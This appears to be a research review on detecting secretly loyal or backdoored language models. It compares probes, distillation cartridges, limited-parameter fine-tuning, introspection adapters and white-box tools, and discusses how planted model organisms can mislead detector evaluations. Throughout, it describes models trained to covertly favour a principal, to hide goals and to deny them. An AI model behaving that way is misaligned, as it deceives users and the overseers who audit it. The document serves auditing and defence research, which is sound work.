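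Black-box results also vary a lot between planted models. Across xero91's ten small Qwen models, the highest black-box detection rate per model ranges from 20% to 80%. All ten figures are multiples of 20%, so each may come from as few as five attempts, but they are still strong evidence against the idea that black-box audits of small Qwen models always fail.

### Whether the probe detects loyalty

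2vane accepts that any two fine-tuned models might be separable, but argues that the training data for these two match so closely that only the loyalty can separate them. Side effects of the changed answers and differences between seeds could also separate them. Even very small differences of this kind can produce a nearly perfect score.

Suppose the loyal model's activations are shifted from the control's by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,536 dimensions. A probe that used just one dimension would have an AUROC of about 0.53. If the dimensions vary independently, the best possible probe combines them into a separation of

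0.1 × √1,536 = 3.9 standard deviations,

which gives an AUROC of 0.997. Real activations are correlated, and a probe fitted on limited data won't find the ideal weights. But a high AUROC clearly doesn't require a large difference between the models, or one with any particular meaning.

Testing the probe on new prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the same shift may be present on every prompt. Even with thousands of prompts, the test still compares only one loyal model with one control.

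2vane's code includes null tests for the probe and permutation tests for the regression on the principal's stakes, but the project's description mentions no comparison between two controls. In a typical null test, the experimenter randomly shuffles the "loyal" and "control" labels and refits the probe. This is a useful check for overfitting, since a linear probe with more dimensions than examples can fit almost any set of labels. If the AUROC on held-out prompts falls to about 0.5 after shuffling, the original score probably wasn't due to overfitting. The test can't rule out that the probe learned to recognise the two particular models rather than loyalty, because shuffling removes both patterns.

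*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports a similar problem with probes intended to catch sandbagging. The probes caught 89% of cases in an evaluation that mixed different models, but only 2% when the comparison was within the same model. They also distinguished between two honest models with high accuracy. The models in that evaluation were probably less alike than 2vane's pair, so the result doesn't show that the LoyalLens probe has the same problem, but it does make the missing comparison important.

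Two further experiments would help:

- **Control against control.** The experimenter would fit a new probe to separate two controls trained on the same data with different seeds. If its AUROC were also 1.00, the original score would be no evidence that the LoyalLens probe detects loyalty. If it were close to 0.5, differences between seeds couldn't explain the original result.
- **New models.** The experimenter would fit a probe on several loyal models and controls, then test it on pairs trained with new seeds. One new pair isn't enough. An accidental pattern would place the new loyal model above its control about half the time, and could do so with an AUROC near 1.

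The number of models limits how convincing the second experiment can be. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even perfectly separating three loyal models from three controls gives a permutation p-value of 0.1. With four of each, there are 35 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

Experimenters could also compare each model with itself. They could give the loyal model and the control prompts that differ only in whether they name the principal or a rival, measure how much each model's activations change, and subtract the control's change from the loyal model's. Any constant difference between the models would cancel out. But this test requires the principal's name, so it loses LoyalLens's main advantage of working on unrelated prompts.

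### Transfer from one principal to another

2vane claims only to detect loyalty to a particular principal, because a probe fitted for one principal did not work for another. Even that claim may be too broad, since nobody has shown that the probe works on a second model loyal to the same principal.

xero91 built ten pairs of loyal and control models specifically to test transfer, and varied whether the principals belonged to the same category. The page describing the models counts more than 28 pairwise probe tests but doesn't give their scores. Eight models make exactly 28 pairs, and xero91 had eight before adding a second corporation and a second ideology. At that stage, the only pairs within a category were the six between nation-states. All ten models make 45 pairs, of which eight are within a category. Any finding about transfer within categories would therefore depend mostly on four countries.

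Successful transfer between these models would also be hard to interpret. All ten slant their answers, so a probe might detect slanted writing in general rather than loyalty. A control model that slants its answers without consistently favouring anyone would help test this.

An auditor would learn more from a probe fitted on nine of the principals at once and tested on the tenth. Such a probe is more likely to rely on something the nine share, whereas a probe fitted on one principal can rely on anything peculiar to that model.

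Research on lie detection gives mixed evidence about whether this would work. Anthropic fine-tuned models to recognise their own lies, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the types used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* suggests that, in models with 1 to 9 billion weights, what a probe learns may depend largely on its dataset. But in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better transfer by training larger probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources.

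If loyalty probes don't transfer, an auditor who doesn't know the principal has to build one for each plausible principal. With four loyal models and four controls per principal, that means training 200 models for 25 principals and 16,000 for 2,000. Using more probes would also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each probe has an independent 5% chance of flagging a clean model, 25 probes have a 72% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

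Auditors can at least put the list in order. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies AI company leaders and state actors as the greatest concerns, partly because senior people at those companies can directly access the training infrastructure. But once auditors have a short list of names, they can also test each name in conversation, which takes far fewer resources than training models. The probe would be worth the extra resources mainly when auditors can't guess the activation condition.

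### Checking whether a denial is a lie

A probe for lies could make the search much less work, because the same probe would work for every candidate principal. The auditor would ask the model whether it secretly favours each candidate and look for a denial that the probe classifies as a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mostly on statements that contradicted an earlier part of the conversation, then applied them to models with hidden goals. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It hadn't been fitted on these two models, so it couldn't have memorised which was which, but with only one pair, it could still have ranked them correctly by luck.

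A second test doesn't need a clean reference model because it compares different goals within one model, using the other goals as controls for the true hidden goal. The probes distinguished the hidden goal from the others with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

At the threshold used in the first test, the probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If those rates held for loyalties, asking the model about each of 2,000 principals would produce about 60 false alarms, which an auditor could follow up with ordinary conversations.

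However, the probe detects statements that the model believes to be false, and a loyal model may have no belief about its loyalty. Someone can train a model to recommend Quillory without teaching it that it favours Quillory, and its denial might then look honest to the probe. *Did you lie?* reports that existing test models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and introduces 13 models whose hidden beliefs the researchers checked in the models' written reasoning. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, earlier probes had failed on those models' hidden goals, while their own probes were highly effective. Those are the right models for testing a lie detector, but a loyalty trained only through demonstrations may be harder to detect.

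### What other methods require

Other methods start from different information. The table lists what each one needs.

| Method | Needs a clean reference model? | What the auditor must already suspect |
|---|---|---|
| LoyalLens probe | Yes, a matched control | Loyalty to a particular principal |
| *Distill to Detect* | Yes, the exact model from which the suspect was trained | Some kind of preference |
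| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | No, if other behaviours serve as controls | A particular behaviour |
| White-box tools in AuditBench | No | Some planted behaviour |
| Introspection adapters | The original model is needed to build the adapter | Some learned behaviour |

### Amplifying a preference by copying it badly

*Distill to Detect* relies on the fact that training a preference into a model slightly changes its word probabilities, even on unrelated prompts. The researchers add a cartridge to a frozen copy of the original model. The cartridge is a small set of numbers that acts like an invisible passage at the start of every prompt. They train it on 5,000 ordinary instructions until the copy's word probabilities resemble the suspect model's. An automated auditor then questions the copy.

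The copy can be easier to audit than the suspect because the cartridge is too small to reproduce everything about the suspect. Suppose that, on unrelated prompts, the planted preference raises the log-probability of "owl" by 2.0, while side effects of training lower it by 1.9. The net increase in the suspect is only 0.1, so it seems almost normal. If the cartridge reproduces the whole preference but only a quarter of the side effects, the increase in the copy is about 1.5.

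The measurements support only part of this explanation. In the owl model, the eight largest components of the change in probabilities contain 86% of the shift towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total change, so the preference is concentrated in a few components, as the theory requires. But if dropping the other components amplified the preference, the share of the owl shift that remains should be above 100%. It was 86% in this model and 80% in a second owl model. The audits are better evidence of amplification.

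Each number below is the share of sessions in which Petri correctly named the planted preference. The two middle rows give results for copies made with adapters or full fine-tuning instead of the cartridge.

| Model questioned | Owls | Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 37% | 33% |
| Copy made with a LoRA adapter | 10% | 47% |
| Copy made by full fine-tuning | 17% | 47% |
| Copy made with a 16-token cartridge | 70% | 100% |

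With 30 sessions per model, the 95% intervals for owls barely overlap, at 22% to 54% for the suspect and 52% to 83% for the cartridge copy. The Fanta result is much clearer. AuditBench's investigator also improved with the cartridge copies, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. In a second model family, Qwen3-4B, Petri's rates rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so even with the cartridge copies it missed the preference in more than half of its sessions.

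The researchers also trained an owl model further on mathematics. Petri then identified the preference through a cartridge copy in 28 of 30 sessions, down from all 30 before the extra training. The rate for owls in the main experiment was only 70%, so differences between checkpoints or cartridges may affect detection more than the mathematics training did.

The experiment included no unbiased fine-tuned model to show how often the method gives false alarms, but the paper does report a frequent one. In about 25% of sessions across both the owl and Fanta models, the auditor concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. An auditor who didn't know the truth would have found this almost as convincing as the 33% for Fanta in the original suspect. If the nuclear claim stayed at 25% in the cartridge copy, Fanta's 100% would stand out.

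The experiment also favours cartridges. The researchers planted each preference by training a model to imitate a copy of itself that had a hidden instruction, such as always to name Fanta as its favourite soda. A cartridge works on the same part of the model as an instruction in the prompt, so it can in principle recreate the hidden instruction. The method still worked when the instruction described the owl or Fanta without naming it, but the researchers acknowledge it may work less well on preferences planted by other means, such as poisoned data.

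The loyalties Lamerton and Roger trained would be a harder test, because their KL penalty suppressed changes on ordinary conversations, and the cartridge has to copy those changes. The owl and Fanta models were also easier to expose, since they often revealed their preference when asked about favourite animals or sodas.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

With limited-parameter fine-tuning, the auditor trains the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the adapter's weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it more easily. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* measures this with the ratio

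R = (score when a share p of the weights can change) / (score when all of them can change),

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training.

One test used Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier search had found prompts that brought out this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained the model separately on examples of each of the three behaviours. With 5% of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. The test didn't need a clean model because the other behaviours served as controls.

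The share of weights has to be small enough to make learning difficult, but large enough to make it possible. Across the paper's five planted pairs, the gap between flawed models and controls was usually widest at 3% to 10% of the weights, but for a model that left tasks unfinished, it was widest at 10% to 50%. An auditor wouldn't know the best share in advance, and trying many shares increases the chance of a false alarm.

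The method also separated all seven eligible AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, with five training seeds for each comparison. The examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI laws, the examples included dismissals of safety checks and calls for companies to release models quickly. The 95% interval for the success rate is 65% to 100%, but it applies only to models whose behaviour was already obvious on the right prompts, because the researchers had screened out the others.

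The AuditBench models had also gone through two rounds of fine-tuning that the original Qwen had not, which might have made them easier to change in general. The researchers could test this by training each AuditBench model on the examples meant for the other six, much as they did with their own five models.

The method's great advantage for secret loyalties is that the auditor doesn't need to know the activation condition. Examples that openly favour the principal in any setting might be enough, but the auditor has to name the principal to write them. AuditBench's secret loyalty was among the behaviours the researchers screened out, so they have no result for a loyalty. They also don't estimate how often the method misses hidden behaviours or reports ones that aren't there.

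An auditor could write a set of examples for each plausible principal and see which principal the suspect model learns to favour most easily. In the paper's experiments on models with 8 billion weights, training runs averaged about 18 minutes on one GPU. Testing 25 principals with three seeds each, once training a limited set of weights and once training all of them, would take 150 runs, or about 44 GPU-hours. Testing 2,000 principals would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. The auditor should run the same tests on a clean model if one is available, since any model may learn to favour a popular brand more easily than an obscure one.

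### White-box tools in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated investigator five white-box tools to use alongside ordinary chat. Two steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, one to make it more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. The logit lens treats the activations at an intermediate layer as though they were the final ones and shows which words they would predict. The last tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

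Shenoy and colleagues found that none of the white-box tools did as well as text continuation, the best black-box tool. The best white-box tool, the activation oracle, had a success rate of 44%. Steering towards honesty had a success rate of 22.3%, which was worse than chat alone.

The white-box tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. With models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%, which is the more relevant result for a loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's.

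The activations may contain signs of the behaviour even when the success rate is low. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, because it used them too little, couldn't separate signal from noise or didn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. A human expert might do better with the same tools.

### Training models to describe what they learned

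Introspection adapters produce evidence that is easier to use, because the model answers in plain language. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of these versions, makes it describe its behaviour. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones. To test a suspect model trained from the same original model, the auditor attaches the adapter and asks the model whether it has any unusual behaviours.

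The adapter produced correct descriptions for 50 of AuditBench's 56 models. The automated investigator succeeded 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method, according to Shenoy and colleagues. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text continuation, the best black-box tool. The one-point difference is well within the noise, so the adapter may be no better than text continuation.

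Larger models seem to benefit more. On behaviours held back from the adapter's training, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-weight one, but these behaviours resembled the ones used in training. In a separate experiment on the 14-billion-weight model, the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench was only about 10%, even with a varied training set.

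Three other tests suggest what an adapter might miss in a secretly loyal model. The first used a model with 52 habits, all serving the hidden goal of scoring well with the system that graded it. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never the goal. An adapter might similarly reveal that a model loyal to Quillory praises the company's audit logs without revealing that the model favours the company.

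The second used nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's output revealed the loss of refusals in seven of them but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages during training. A loyalty's activation condition also often appears only in users' messages, so an adapter might reveal the favouritism without revealing which users receive it.

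In the third test, the behaviour was already in the model when the researchers began training the adapter. Correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. The drop matters if someone planted the loyalty before the point at which the auditor assumes the model was clean.

False confessions are the biggest problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models with no specially trained behaviour, the models tended to claim behaviours from the adapter's own training set. An adapter trained on many examples of secret loyalty might therefore make a clean model confess to one. An auditor can question a suspect model without a clean reference model, but needs one to judge whether the answer is evidence of a loyalty. The original model may be a poor reference, since it seemed to make more false confessions than fine-tuned models did in these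 tests. A version fine-tuned on similar data without the loyalty would be better, but an auditor of a commercial model is unlikely to have one.

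## Judging whether a planted model is a fair test

An auditor who correctly names a planted loyalty may have found the loyalty itself, or only traces of how the experimenters planted it. Suppose a detector works on the Quillory models because all their training conversations were about monitoring software. It could still fail on a commercial model that picked up the same preference from a few thousand conversations scattered through its ordinary training data.

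### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues found such marks in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where a model's activations on unrelated text revealed the topic of its fine-tuning. This probably happens because narrow training data doesn't penalize a general shift towards the topic. If every example is about cake, making baking words more probable in every context helps with all of them. Ordinary examples do penalize that shift, because it makes the model worse at answering questions about tax or football. According to Szablewski and colleagues, Minder's team found that as little as one unrelated example for every ten about the planted behaviour reliably weakened the marks.

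A real loyalty might leave much fainter traces than one planted by narrow training, especially if it came from a small part of a large and varied dataset. A high detection rate on narrowly trained models may therefore overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

### One preference planted seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 models from two small open ones, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and planted three harmless behaviours. The behaviour closest to a loyalty is a preference for Italian food, which leads the model to suggest Italian dishes when a user leaves the choice open.

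Six of the seven methods train a finished model on documents describing the behaviour, on demonstrations of it, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. Each of these three kinds of training is run once with the planted data alone and once with an equal amount of ordinary data added. The seventh method reruns a stage of OLMo's own training that used 378,301 preference pairs, with about 1.2% of the pairs rewritten to favour Italian food. It is the most realistic of the seven because the model learns the preference along with everything else.

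To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions showed the behaviour about equally often. Most showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the seventh version's. The table gives the results for the Italian-food models built on OLMo. The detection score is the average probability that the logit lens gives to words a judge linked to Italian food, when applied to the difference between each model's activations and those of its ancestor.

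| Training method | Rate of favouring Italian food | Detection score, second-to-last layer | Detection score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0% | – | – |
| DPO within the original training | 11.5% | 0.27% | 0.009% |
| DPO afterwards, with ordinary data | 12.9% | 1.9% | 0.98% |
| DPO afterwards, alone | 14.5% | 0.11% | 0.012% |
| Demonstrations, with ordinary data | 9.2% | 0.009% | 0.002% |
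| Demonstrations alone | 11.3% | 0.010% | 0.016% |
| Documents, with ordinary data | 14.0% | 0% | 0.011% |
| Documents alone | 11.5% | 0.018% | 0.021% |

The models behave similarly, but one scores at least seven times as high as any other at both layers. The rest of the ranking is unstable. The most realistic model comes second at one layer and sixth at the next, and some of the smallest scores are probably noise.

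Matching the models on behaviour rules out that some were easier to detect because they favoured Italian food much more often. However, it controls only for that rate on 435 test prompts, and the rates are less closely matched once the original model's 3% is subtracted. The weakest version favoured Italian food about 6 points more often than the original model, and the strongest 11.5 points more often, nearly twice the increase. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, since each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

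The adjustments that made the models behave alike also made their training differ in other ways. The high-scoring model was trained for 16 steps, at ten times the learning rate of the version trained by DPO on the planted data alone, which took 20 steps. The 17-fold gap between their scores at the second-to-last layer could come entirely from the learning rate rather than the ordinary data.

The same problem affects the paper's finding on mixing. With an activation oracle, the tool that describes activations in words, adding ordinary data lowered the detection score in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but a model trained on mixed data may need more planted examples to reach the same behaviour rate, and the extra examples could restore the traces. To plant the cake facts in OLMo by DPO, for example,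 Szablewski and colleagues used about 6,750 planted examples with ordinary data and 2,700 without it.

The training method also affected results with the activation oracle. An investigator using the oracle found the right behaviour 41% of the time on average across the whole suite, but only 11% for the models that acquired the behaviour within a larger training stage. These scores again relied on comparison with an ancestor. When the oracle had only the Italian-food models' own activations, its accuracy was roughly the same for every training method.

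Copying a behaviour into another model gives better evidence that detectors respond to how the experimenters planted it. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the planted models' answers and again matched the behaviour rates. The oracle's average accuracy fell from 41% to 16%. They suggest that the original fine-tuning data, which the copies were not trained on, had an unnatural style. The copies may also represent the behaviour differently internally, so the drop doesn't show that the oracle had relied only on that style.

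The results of black-box tests can depend on the training method as well. AuditBench's text-continuation tool succeeded far more often on models trained on documents than on those trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviour between the two groups, so the document-trained models may also have had stronger habits. Still, a tool that makes a model recite its training documents would do little to detect a loyalty that no documents describe.

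### Damage to the rest of the model

Fine-tuning can also harm abilities unrelated to the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose testing for this before using a model to judge detectors. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold a decent conversation.

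Their tests cover three things:

- **Installation.** The model should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and much less often when the experimenter removes it.
- **Retained ability.** The model should do about as well as the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where another model grades its answers to ordinary requests.
- **Naturalness.** A judge who has seen examples from both models should be unable to tell whose reasoning it is reading, and should therefore be right 50% of the time. Words decoded from the activation differences on unrelated text should not reveal the planted behaviour.

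Wang and colleagues ran these tests on the OLMo models from the previous table.

| Training method | Chat score out of 10 | Reasoning correctly identified | Decoded words that reveal the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.34 | 50% | 0% |
| DPO within the original training | 5.16 | 51% | 0.5% |
| DPO afterwards, with ordinary data | 4.60 | 54% | 0% |
| DPO afterwards, alone | 5.19 | 56% | 5.5% |
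| Demonstrations, with ordinary data | 3.79 | 60% | 0% |
| Demonstrations alone | 4.56 | 55% | 0.2% |
| Documents, with ordinary data | 3.67 | 58% | 0.3% |
| Documents alone | 4.84 | 53% | 4.6% |

The versions trained with ordinary data left fewer readable traces, but they were also worse at conversation. An experimenter who looked only at the last column would have chosen the model with the lower chat score every time. The margin of error on the chat scores is about half a point, so the drop is fairly clear for demonstrations and documents but could be chance for DPO. The ordinary data may not have caused the drop, because two of the three mixed versions also had higher learning rates, and about 36% of the chat data used for mixing turned out to be duplicates.

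The two tests for traces also give conflicting results. The model with by far the highest logit-lens score has no revealing words in this table, while the two models with the most revealing words have low logit-lens scores. The tests covered different layers and text, so neither is wrong, but passing one of them is weak evidence that a model is free of traces.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own models to have biases in medical advice, such as recommending more aggressive treatment to young patients. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. The trained models picked up the formatting of the chat data, and in one test 11% of their solutions contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data by default. That advice seems right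 for their models, which had few activation traces to remove, but less so for a model with obvious traces.

### How damage affects detection

A damaged model can be harder to audit, even if the damage makes it stand out. Wang and colleagues studied 80 models from an earlier project, Pando, each trained to give yes-or-no advice on buying a car according to a hidden rule. When asked to explain its decision, one of the original models gave no reason because it had learned to produce only a one-word answer. A version retrained by DPO to follow the same rule could still explain itself, which gave the auditor more information.

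Retraining all 80 models allowed a before-and-after comparison. Changes in the validity scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved as an auditing tool, beyond what each rule's depth explained. The logit lens improved more on models that regained more ability. Of the other eight tools, only one showed a significant link with the changes in validity scores, and that link was not robust.

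Among the original 80 models, more capable ones were easier to audit with nearly every tool, mainly because their hidden rules were simpler. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them damages its capabilities less. The correlation appeared even for an auditor who saw only ten of the model's answers, all consistent with the hidden rule, and who therefore couldn't benefit from the model's conversational ability. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for simplicity, the correlations nearly vanished, so an analysis without that control would have been misleading.

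Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens's detection score also correlated strongly with knowledge (a rank correlation of +0.76), chat quality (+0.61) and natural reasoning (+0.58), even without comparing each model to an ancestor. The activation oracle showed no significant correlation.

The logit-lens result may be unreliable. In Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements, the Italian-food models scored at most about 0.01% on this version of the test, and even their highest scores were at or below the noise floor. Wang and colleagues did read the decoded words for the submarine models, another family in the suite, and found that the words revealed more in the less damaged models. But they also report that the difference between DPO and other training accounts for most of the correlation. Running the test on the original model would help, because if it scored as high as the DPO models,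 the lens would be detecting their resemblance to the original rather than the planted behaviour.

Of 603 candidate medical models, 163 had the intended bias strongly enough to use. Among those biased by the patient's race, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more of the bias in models with better medical knowledge (correlation +0.49). But among those biased by gender, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40).

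The validity scores did much worse at predicting whether an automated auditor would identify the bias. Of 60 correlations, one was significant after correction. The researchers corrected the tests in twelve groups of five, so the chance of at least one false positive would be 46% if the groups were independent. An experimenter therefore can't assume that damage makes a detection rate too high or too low, or adjust the rate by a fixed amount. Avoiding the damage is safer, and Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, which preserved ability better than ordinary fine-tuning for all three biases.

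### Checks before trusting a detection score

The two papers supply thresholds for some of the properties that a planted model should have.

| Check | Threshold or target |
|---|---|
| The behaviour appears when it should | At least 60% of the time for age and race biases, 75% for gender (Wang and colleagues) |
| It mostly disappears without the condition | At most 30% for age and race, 5% for gender (Wang and colleagues) |
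| It stays out of unrelated conversations | Below 1.5% for models copied from planted ones (Szablewski and colleagues) |
| Versions under comparison behave alike | Within 5 points of a reference version, not always achieved (Szablewski and colleagues) |
| Knowledge and chat quality survive | As close as possible to the original, with no cut-off |
| Reasoning looks normal | A judge identifies it about 50% of the time, with no cut-off |
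| Activations don't give the topic away | About 0% revealing words, with no cut-off |
| The detector's score is above noise | Above the top of a 95% interval from judges meant for other behaviours (Szablewski and colleagues) |

The installation thresholds depend on the behaviour. The original Llama model already gave the biased answer to about 30% of the age questions, 26% of the race questions and 4% of the gender questions, so a limit of 5% would have been impossible to meet for the first two. Lamerton and Roger's main models, which activated about 70% of the time with the condition and 2% without it, would pass the thresholds for age and race but narrowly miss the one for gender. The xero91 model that behaved loyally in 50% of conversations with the condition and 45% without it would fail all of them.

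Where the sources give no cut-off for acceptable quality loss, the matched control can provide one. If the loyal model and the control both lose half a point of chat quality, that loss can't explain why a detector separates them. If only the loyal model gets worse, the detector may be picking up the lower quality rather than the loyalty.

A model that passes every check could still be unrealistic, because resemblance to the original is only a proxy for realism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters could train models to score well on these measures without making the models better tests. Planting the same loyalty by several methods is a more useful precaution. A detector that finds the loyalty whether it was planted with documents, demonstrations or DPO is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one method.

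### A goal or a conditioned response

Even an undamaged model may have learned only a habit of choosing its principal. A model trained on thousands of conversations that recommend Quillory to hospitals may just have learned to associate words about hospitals with the vendor's name, which critics can fairly call a conditioned response.

Whether a planted model has a real goal or only a habit matters more for some detectors than for others. Counting recommendations works equally well in both cases. A lie detector works only if the model believes something that contradicts its denial, and a test for scheming works only on a model that can scheme. It isn't clear whether testing on a habit overstates or understates how well a detector would find a real goal. A real goal might be easier to find because it affects many decisions, or harder because the model can work out when to hide it.

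*Did you lie?*, published in June 2026, offers some of the better evidence that planted models can have hidden beliefs. Its 13 test models use a fact in their written reasoning and then deny it, which training them only to deny the fact would not produce.

However, a model could believe that it favours Quillory without having Quillory's success as a goal. Models chosen because their reasoning reveals a belief are also unusually easy to audit for anyone who can read that reasoning. The method can't check models that don't reason in writing or that conceal the belief in their reasoning too.

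Planted behaviours can differ widely in how often they appear in a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained the medical models only to pick an answer, then asked them to reason step by step. When they chose the biased answer, the race-biased models used the patient's race in their reasoning 79% of the time, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Auditors with black-box access did best on the models that mentioned the bias most often (a correlation of +0.79).

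The age bias looks more like a conditioned response, although a model's explanation could also omit its real reason. Even the race-biased models produced medical justifications, such as genetic differences in metabolism, which explain a choice but don't amount to a goal.

A better test of whether a model has a goal would give it a way to help its principal that never appeared in training, and vary how much the principal stands to gain. LoyalLens varied the stakes, but its small models did not respond to the changes. Until larger models pass a test like this, the detection results apply to planted preferences and provide little evidence about loyal schemers.

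### Deployed models

An outside auditor of a commercial model has neither a matched control nor a known answer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4's consultation of Elon Musk's views. This behaviour could come from a deliberately planted loyalty, an instruction from the company, or the model's own inference that its maker's owner is a relevant authority.

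An auditor can narrow this down by asking the model to assess the same policy proposal under the names of several equally prominent people, and checking whether it rates the proposal more favorably under one name. If the model looks up opinions before answering, the auditor could supply search results that reverse that person's stated position and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, and reversing other people's positions has no such effect, that person's views influence the answer.

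On planted models, name swaps worked best when the auditor already knew the activation condition. Here the auditor can only guess it from the questions where someone noticed the behaviour. The people named also differ in relevant ways, so a model may rightly give more weight to an engineer's opinion on rockets than to a singer's. And a swap can't show why the model gives one person special weight, so it can't establish that anyone intended this.

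Other developers' models provide a rough control. If they also look up the same person's opinions, the person's prominence is a likely explanation. If only one company's model does so, the cause is probably that company's training, instructions or search tools, but the comparison can't show which. In Parikh's experiment, Anthropic's models recommended Claude far more often than other companies' models did, which could happen without anyone planting a secret loyalty. Agreement between developers' models doesn't prove they are unbiased, because models trained on similar data, or on each other's answers, may share a bias.

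A single suspect also gives weak statistical evidence. If an auditor tests models from five developers and the suspect favours the person most, that would happen by chance one time in five. A stronger design would test every model on the chief executives of all five companies. There are 120 ways to pair five models with five executives, so if the true pairing showed more favouritism than any other, the p-value would be 1/120, or about 0.008. That would show that models tend to favour their own makers' leaders, but not that any particular company had planted a loyalty.

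When an audit of a deployed model finds nothing, the auditor has to use a detection rate from planted models to judge how much that result lowers the probability of a loyalty. Suppose the prior probability is 10% and the audit never raises false alarms. If the detection rate is 41%, the activation oracle's average accuracy in Szablewski and colleagues' suite, a clean result would lower the probability to about 6%. If it is 11%, the figure for their more realistically trained models, the probability would fall only to 9%. Both rates come from audits that could compare the suspect model with an ancestor known to be clean, which an outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't do.
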